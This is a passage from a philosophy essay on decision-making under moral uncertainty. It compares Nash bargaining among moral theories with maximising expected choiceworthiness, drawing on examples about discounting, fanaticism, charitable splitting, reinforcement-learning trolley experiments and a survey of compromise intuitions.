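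This works only for arguments that the delegates can foresee in outline. A person often changes her moral views because of a consideration that had never occurred to her, and no clause will cover that. She must then choose between the old contract and her present credences without further help from bargaining theory.

The delegates may also disagree about whether she should look for arguments at all. Plant describes a philanthropist with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in two theories who suspects that studying moral philosophy would leave her at 0.5 in each. The first theory's delegate would want her to study and the second's would not. (Plant reverses the two, apparently by mistake.) But if she is sure she will end up at 0.5, she should adopt that credence now. If her credences are coherent, her current credence in a theory equals the average of those she might end up with. And delegates who are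 certain of their own theories may both want her to study, for the same reason that both would pay Lloyd's oracle.

### Delegates who discount the future differently

Delegates can share every factual belief and still disagree about timing. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who always choose the option with the larger total utility for the two of them. Constantine values a benefit tomorrow at 0.5 times the same benefit today, and Patience at 0.8 times. They can each have 10 units of utility on one day or 15 on the next.

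| Choice | Total for 10 units on the earlier day | Total for 15 units on the later day |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

Asked today about tomorrow's choice, they plan to wait for the 15 units. When tomorrow comes, they face the choice in the first row and take the 10. Constantine would always take the 10 units and Patience would always wait, but their joint decision changes because Constantine's discounted utilities count for less in the total the further off the choice is.

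In the published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv prove a more general result. If the members of a group discount the future differently and consume a common stream of benefits, every way of combining their utility functions, not just adding them, is time-inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous preferences or follows a single member.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the proof assumes the group ranks future streams in the same way on every date. A group can be consistent if its weights change, but each member's weight must be multiplied every day by that member's own discount factor. Tomorrow, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. The weighted totals are then 13 for taking the 10 units and 13.35 for waiting, so the couple keep to their plan. After ten days, Patience has about 110 times Constantine's weight.

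Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which people chose for a group whose members discounted differently. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the planners made only one-off choices between fixed streams. Nobody checked a period later whether the planners would abandon their plans.

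This problem arises among moral theories only if at least two of them discount benefits at different constant rates simply because the benefits come later, and measure the delay from the moment of choice. A utilitarian theory that counts welfare equally at all times and a theory that permits some preference for the near future would be enough. Discounting for the risk that a benefit never arrives doesn't cause the problem, because the theories' delegates share the person's estimate of that risk.

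MEC has the same problem, since it is also a weighted sum. Suppose a person has a credence of one half in each of two theories, one that discounts as Constantine does and one that discounts as Patience does. If she reapplies MEC every day with her credences as the weights, she makes plans to wait and then breaks them. If she keeps to her first plan, after ten days she has to act as though her credence in the patient theory were more than 99 per cent, even though it is still one half.

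Bargaining at least gives a reason for the weights to drift. The impatient delegate traded later influence for more influence early on, and both delegates expected to gain. Millner and Heal give a similar example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally at 60. Ada spends hers fast and Bertha saves. A planner who again weighed the twins equally ten years later would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which Millner and Heal expect most people to find unfair. A moral theory can't complain of unfairness as Bertha can, but a patient delegate who expected to lose the later influence he had traded for would have little reason to give up influence early on.

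## How much high stakes and compromise should count

A delegate can trade influence over one decision for influence over another only if one decision matters more than the other according to his theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two ways of measuring how much a decision matters. The first is to compare theories directly, for example by saying that eating a pig is more serious on one theory than on another, which requires an exchange rate between their units. The second is to compare the decision with typical choices under the same theory, which requires only that theory's own numbers.

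In their example, a person has a credence of 0.60 in a view on which eating meat is fine and 0.40 in a view on which it is as bad as cannibalism. She likes vegetarian food almost as much as meat, so she would lose very little by abstaining, and it seems she should abstain. Under My Favourite Theory, she may order the meat. Under MEC, she should abstain if the two views share anything like a common unit. If her delegates bargain over this one dinner, she has a 60 per cent chance of eating meat, because stakes don't affect a Nash bargain over two options when the fallback is each view's worst score.

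Stakes within a theory begin to count when the delegates negotiate over several decisions at once, as they did when Jenny decided about a killing and a donation together. But they may still not help the vegetarian side. Suppose that, on the strict view, little is wrong with this person's life except what she eats. Then most of the choices that matter on that view are meals, tonight's dinner matters no more than the others, and the view's delegate has no lesser matter to give up in exchange. A theory on which her life contains a thousand grave wrongs gets no more influence than one on which it contains a thousand small ones. People who think she should abstain because cannibalism is so much worse than a dull dinner are comparing stakes across theories, whether or not they can say how to convert between them.

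### A life devoted to insects

Following the highest stakes can also lead to fanaticism. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human being. (The draft overstates the gap as 11 or 12 orders of magnitude, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) If she gives insect sentience a credence of one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects is 10¹³, over a thousand times the human population. She therefore devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, though she is still almost sure that the project is worthless.

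As written, this is mainly a case of doubt about facts. Heiyau doesn't know whether insects feel anything, and bargaining among moral theories doesn't resolve that. A utilitarian delegate who shares her beliefs would average over the possibilities and spend his whole share on insects. If she had a credence of 0.60 in utilitarianism, 60 per cent of her money could still go to them. Negotiation limits the damage to that delegate's share, but it doesn't make him less fanatical. MEC and bargaining would lead to different choices if Heiyau knew what insects feel and gave a credence of 0.01 to a theory on which their suffering matters as much as ours.

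Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether fanaticism is a fault, because a low-credence theory sometimes ought to prevail. They describe a woman who is nearly certain of consequentialism but hesitates to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she can't quite dismiss the view that killing is terribly wrong. Her hesitation seems reasonable and Heiyau's devotion seems mad, even though the credences may be the same in both cases.

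Bargaining can distinguish the two if the delegates negotiate over enough decisions. Suppose the larger theory has a credence of 0.99, the smaller one has 0.01, and each theory's fallback is its worst score. The smaller theory's delegate asks for one concession that would make the larger theory lose a fraction ε of what it has at stake in the talks. If the delegates agree to grant it with probability t, and otherwise give the larger theory its best plan, the Nash product is proportional to (1 − εt)^0.99 × t^0.01. This is largest at t = 0.01/ε, or at t = 1 if ε is 0.01 or less. The smaller theory's delegate is therefore certain to get the concession if the larger theory would lose no more than 1 per cent of what it has at stake.

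A consequentialist who is planning many years of useful work may well give up that little by refraining from one killing. Devoting a whole life to insects means giving up nearly everything that matters on the larger theory, so ε is close to 1 and the plan gets a probability of about 1 per cent. This fits the intuition well, but it works only in the larger negotiations, which a real person finds hard to conduct. If the delegates discuss the killing alone, the consequentialist kills with a probability of 99 per cent.

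### Multiplying one theory's numbers

Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point about fanaticism with a case they call Lives or Souls. You are confident that you should give to a charity that will use your donation to distribute bed nets and save one child's life. But you have seen evidence that another charity reliably converts people to a religion you have almost no faith in. If the religion is true, each conversion saves a soul from eternal damnation, which is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Under MEC, you should give to the second charity if the value of a soul is large enough, however little you believe in souls.

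Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten, or by a billion, doesn't change which option the Nash solution selects, because every option's product rises by the same factor.

In the moral marketplace, where each delegate owns a share of the money, a credence of 0.001 still gives the religion's delegate $5 of a $5,000 donation. He may be able to get more by giving up his say in other matters, since his theory gives this one so much weight, but he can't get more merely by announcing a higher value for a soul.

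### When the larger party fears a breakdown

A theory with little credence can still win a Nash bargain if the other side is desperate to avoid failure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the exact condition for two theories and two options. Theory 1 prefers option a₁ and theory 2 prefers option a₂. The agreement is a₂ for certain if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

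where p, u and d are the credences, scores and disagreement scores. The first bracket is what theory 1 loses by giving way, divided by what it still gains over a breakdown. It shrinks as a breakdown gets worse for theory 1. The second bracket stays close to 1 if theory 2 thinks a breakdown hardly worse than losing the argument.

Heiyau's case can meet this condition. Suppose the theories are negotiating over whether she leads an ordinary decent life or the insect life, and if the talks fail she does nothing at all. On the insect theory, doing nothing is about as bad as leading an ordinary life, since neither helps insects. On the ordinary theory, doing nothing is a catastrophe, because her children go unfed and her patients untreated. Suppose also that the ordinary theory scores the ordinary life 1 and the insect life 0, while the insect theory scores the insect life 1 and both the ordinary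 life and a breakdown in talks 0.

| Ordinary theory's score for a breakdown | Chance of the insect life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −49 | 50% |
| −99 or lower | 100% |

The ordinary theory has a credence of 0.99 in every row. Its delegate gives way because he would lose too much if the talks failed, not because of the number of insects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, since that depends on a fallback the theorist has to choose. If the fallback is a random dictator and there are only two options, the delegate doesn't give way, and the insect life keeps its 1 per cent chance. If the fallback is "doing nothing", a nearly incredible theory can determine how she lives, even though that fallback looked safer for keeping a bargainer's choices consistent from one set of options to another.

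### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Avoiding fanaticism may require accepting some other problem. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or intransitive, and discusses moral uncertainty as one application.

Suppose you are certain to get something good and are offered a series of swaps. Each swap lowers your chance of winning by a thousandth of its current value but makes the prize much larger. If at every stage some prize is large enough to make the swap worthwhile, each gamble can be better than the one before. After 20,000 swaps, your chance of winning anything is about one in 490 million, yet if "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure thing. Accepting this conclusion is called recklessness. The only alternatives are to deny transitivity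 or to accept timidity, the view that at some stage no prize, however large, could make up for losing a thousandth of your chance.

In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis gives everyday examples. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party you could afford only by winning tomorrow's lottery.

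For moral uncertainty, the chance becomes a credence in a theory and the prize becomes what is at stake if that theory is true. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) accepts every swap of a slightly lower credence for much higher stakes, so it is reckless unless something limits the numbers. Some philosophers think that utilities have an upper limit, or that a rational person may give the most outlandish hypotheses zero credence. The parliament's votes can form cycles. The Nash solution looks timid because, when two theories disagree about two options and the worst scores are the fallback, cutting a theory's credence from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent cuts the chance that its preferred option is chosen by the same amount, even if its stakes have grown a millionfold.

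A defender of bargaining can reply that nothing has grown a millionfold, because without a common unit one can't compare the stakes on one theory with those on its successor. The argument then doesn't apply between theories. This is Lloyd's view of "amplified" theories, and it is consistent. But anyone who says that the meat-eater should abstain because cannibalism matters more than a slight preference in taste has already compared stakes across theories. One can't use that comparison against my favourite theory and then reject it as meaningless when it leads to Heiyau's insects.

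### Trimming the extremes

Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale and look for a rule that resists extreme scores. They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, one could add theories with a combined credence of at most k that alone would determine the ranking, even if all the other theories disagreed. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k above zero. The worst-case rule maximin is too, because it ignores credences.

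One of their replacements is a trimmed mean. For each option, it leaves out the theories that give the lowest and highest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, their firefighting robot ignores the deontological theory in which it has a credence of 0.01 and enters the left room. A group of theories with a combined credence of k or less can't dominate the result, but a group with more still can.

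The theories that trimming leaves out depend on the scores, so they can differ from one option to the next. As a result, an option can fall in the ranking because a theory gives it a higher score. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.62, and score an option at 9.9, 0 and 10. With k at 0.1, the theories giving the lowest and highest scores both have too much credence to be trimmed, so the average is about 6.99. If the first theory's score rises to 10.1, it becomes the highest, so the rule leaves that theory out and the average of the other two is about 6.74.

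Their other replacement, the weighted median, is not fanatical at any k. It picks the option whose middle score is highest, counting each score in proportion to credence. But as Szabo and colleagues admit, any theory with more than half the credence determines every choice. The manager with the weak colleague has a credence of 0.60 in utilitarianism, so the median selects writing the false letter, however badly the other two theories score it. In her case, the method gives the same answer as my favourite theory and is just as insensitive to stakes.

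### A car or bed nets

George has saved up for a car. Under MEC, he should give the money away if he has even a slight credence in Singer's view that he must, because the common-sense view gives him no moral reason to keep it. This holds even if Singer's view doesn't treat the stakes as enormous.

According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, MacAskill and colleagues suggest adding George's self-interested reasons. The car then has some weight on the common-sense view, so George has to give only if his credence in Singer's view is high enough, as in the earlier estimate based on a drowning child.

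Self-interest also helps with bargaining, because the common-sense delegate's indifference made the Nash product useless. If he wants the car, he has a reason to defend his share. Suppose George has $4,000 and a credence of 0.10 in Singer's view. In the marketplace, $400 goes to the bed nets and $3,600 to the car. Kaczmarek and colleagues like that this demand grows with the credence.

A compromise that looks moderate can be worse for one party than a gamble, and no better for the other. If the car costs $4,000, George would give $400 to the nets and have too little left to buy it, so neither delegate would get their ideal. The delegates could do better with a lottery that has a 10 per cent chance of giving all the money to the nets and otherwise buys the car. Singer's delegate would still expect $400 to reach the nets, and the other delegate would have a 90 per cent chance of the car instead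 of none.

### Splitting the money or tossing for it

Compromise is most appealing when money is easy to divide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can spend his charity budget on reducing poverty or improving animal welfare. He knows what the money would do but not how much animal suffering matters, and each project is enormously better than the other on one of his two moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report anecdotally that in such cases many people feel strongly drawn to splitting the money rather than giving it all to one project.

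Suppose James has £10,000 and a credence of 0.60 in the theory that favours the poverty project. If every pound does as much good as the last, under MEC he gives everything to one project, unless the two tie, in which case any split is equally good. Under the Nash solution, with each theory's worst score as the fallback, he gives £6,000 to the poverty project and £4,000 to the animal project, which looks like a clear success for bargaining.

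But the Nash bargaining rule ranks splitting the money equally with tossing a weighted coin that sends James's whole £10,000 to the poverty project with a probability of 60 per cent and to the animals otherwise. On the first theory, £6,000 for certain is worth the same as a 60 per cent chance of £10,000. On the second, £4,000 for certain is worth the same as a 40 per cent chance of £10,000. The Nash product uses only each theory's expected score, so it is the same for the split and the coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin, and they count this against the rule.

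If thousands of donors each tossed the coin, their gifts would add up to roughly a 60–40 split, so perhaps it doesn't matter whether each of them splits or tosses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this defence of the coin introduces a problem of coordinating with others, and that one should first settle what a single uncertain person ought to do.

Their objection is good, but it applies to more than Nash's rule. If each theory really is indifferent between the split and the coin, then any rule that follows the theories' unanimous indifference must be indifferent too. MEC is such a rule, and it avoids the objection only because, with unequal credences, it ranks giving everything to one project above both the split and the coin. Someone who insists on the split over the coin has a preference that neither of her theories supports.

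The theories may not be indifferent between the split and the coin. If each project's value grows with the square root of its funding, both theories prefer the split, since √0.6 is about 0.77 and √0.4 is about 0.63. MEC on a common scale then also splits the money, giving about £6,900 to the poverty project and £3,100 to the animals, while the Nash solution still divides it £6,000 to £4,000. On this explanation, the intuition in favour of splitting is a sound judgement about diminishing returns and gives little support to bargaining.

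The marketplace results in the split because the delegates start there and, as with Jane's deworming pills and soup kitchens, have nothing to trade. This doesn't mean that the split ranks above the coin flip. Kaczmarek and colleagues find proportional giving attractive only where the projects don't interfere with each other and the gift is more important than the person's other decisions according to both theories. If it is more important according to only one theory, they think that theory should get priority here, and the other can get priority in other decisions.

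### Trolleys on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied some of these ideas in an early computer experiment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score well. Their agents moved around small grids where a runaway trolley was about to hit X people. Each agent divided its credence between a utilitarian theory and a deontological one.

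In "Nash voting", one of Ecoffet and Lehman's two rules, each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by credence. The name is misleading because it refers to Nash equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing only its own strategy, and not to the Nash bargaining solution. The theories compete for control and make no agreements, and Ecoffet and Lehman point out that an equilibrium can leave every party worse off than it might have been. Their other rule, variance voting, puts the theories on a common scale by their variance and adds up the weighted scores, so it is a version of MEC.

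In the basic problem, the agent could throw a switch so that a trolley killed one person instead of X people. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X, because each theory had only one decision to use its votes on. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the theories began to save votes if little was at stake in the first. High stakes then made some difference, but only relative to the other decisions a theory might need its votes for. Variance voting responded to X even with a single trolley. It scaled each theory's scores by their average spread over the situations the agent could meet, so a large X stood out.

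A harder problem added a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Throw the switch and hit two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, agents under Nash voting never threw the switch. Each theory put its votes on its favourite action, and the stronger theory won. Agents occasionally threw the switch when the theories had been trained without information about which opponent they would face, which made tactical voting harder. Under variance voting, agents threw the switch whenever the credences were fairly close.

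With X at 5 and the worst scores as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is also to throw the switch, with probability 1, at any credence from 0.25 to 0.75. Throwing it gives each theory a gain of 3, while each of the other actions gives one theory 4 and the other nothing. The failure to compromise is therefore evidence against competitive voting but not against bargaining.

Variance voting had a fault of its own, which appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would set off a disaster, worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Both theories rank pressing it last, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously thrown the switch. In a calculation for a single choice with X at 5 and no button, the agent throws the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50. Adding the button and rescaling raises that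 threshold to about 0.89. Nash voting gave the same results with the button as without it.

The trolley cases were simplified and the experimenters chose the scores, so the results illustrate how the rules behave rather than which is right. Later work in machine ethics has mostly taken other approaches. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets the people affected rank theories, and any gain on a higher-ranked theory takes priority over every gain on a lower one. Stakes on the lower theory can only break ties, and theories of equal rank need a separate procedure. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning to unfamiliar cases, using 680 ambiguous scenarios. This training might produce better delegates, but it doesn't address how they should settle their differences. *MoralityGym* (2026) offers a benchmark for agents that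 must respect a hierarchy of moral demands over a series of decisions. Szabo and Modgil suggest that future systems should use structured dialogue and argument to bring in ethical information that scores leave out.

### What people call the best compromise

Philosophers usually test these rules against their own intuitions, but Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked other people for theirs. Participants in the United States imagined that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or lower the cost of a medical visit. Participants had to say which proposal was the best compromise.

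In one scenario, the proposals would save the groups these amounts per visit:

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the benefits favours the second proposal, while multiplying them, as in the Nash product, favours the third. Moore and colleagues split participants into four groups. One group saw a chart of areas, which matched the sum, another saw a chart of volumes, which matched the product, a third saw both charts, and a fourth saw neither. Each group had 102 participants and gave 216 answers about scenarios on which the two rules disagreed.

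People chose the product's proposal in 116 to 165 of the 216 answers in each condition, or 54 to 76 per cent. They chose the sum's proposal in 24 to 38, or 11 to 18 per cent, well below the third that guessing would produce. The product's proposal was more popular even among people who saw only the chart designed to suit the sum. The product also did better than maximin and a version of the sum that penalised inequality. As a check, the researchers included scenarios in which the product and the sum agreed. Between 42 and 76 per cent of answers to these matched the two rules' shared choice, and people did worst without a chart, so some of the answers were probably confused.

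The answers of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people's did. But on the simpler scenarios, where both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 did better than chance only when the researchers described the steps of the Nash product to it. Its answers favouring the product are therefore poor evidence that it weighs compromises as people do.

Moore and colleagues also estimated how often the choice of rule matters. The two rules disagreed in about 17 per cent of scenarios with random scores, but in only about 1.5 per cent of cases from a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas. In data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare, they disagreed in 0.7 per cent of cases. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on how one turns each dilemma into numbers.

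The survey is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they reject adding up welfare, because they may think the first $51 saved matters more to a group than the next $50. If welfare grows with the square root of the saving, the third proposal has a total of about 21.4 and the second about 21.1, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare also picks the third. Moore and colleagues also used benefits other than money, such as shorter waiting times, but the first day cut from a wait may likewise be worth more than a later one.

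It is even harder to draw conclusions about moral theories from these answers about groups of people. The participants compared dollars with dollars, whereas the main reason for bargaining among theories is that they may have no common unit. People in a group that gets almost nothing have a complaint, but if Sepielli is right, a theory in that position does not. The groups were all the same size, so the answers don't show how much a credence of 0.01 should count. Moore and colleagues also asked for the best compromise, and a person who is unsure what morality requires might agree that the third proposal is the best compromise but still wonder whether she should be looking for a compromise.

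Surveys can correct philosophers who assume everyone shares their reactions. The claim that most donors want to split their money has rested on anecdote, and an experiment could refute it. But we can't choose a rule simply by counting the intuitions it matches, because the intuitions conflict. People want stakes to matter in choosing between meat and vegetables, don't want Heiyau to give her life to insects, and expect "better than" to be transitive. Beckstead and Thomas's argument challenges anyone who holds all three views and thinks stakes are comparable across theories. A survey might show which view people would give up first, but they could still be wrong to give it up.

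A more useful survey would ask people who are torn between two causes to choose among giving everything to one, splitting the money, and tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum. It should also state that each pound does as much good as the last, and check that respondents believe this. If they were content with the coin toss, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection to the Nash rule would be much weaker. If they still insisted on splitting, they would want something that neither the Nash product nor MEC can provide from the theories' scores alone.
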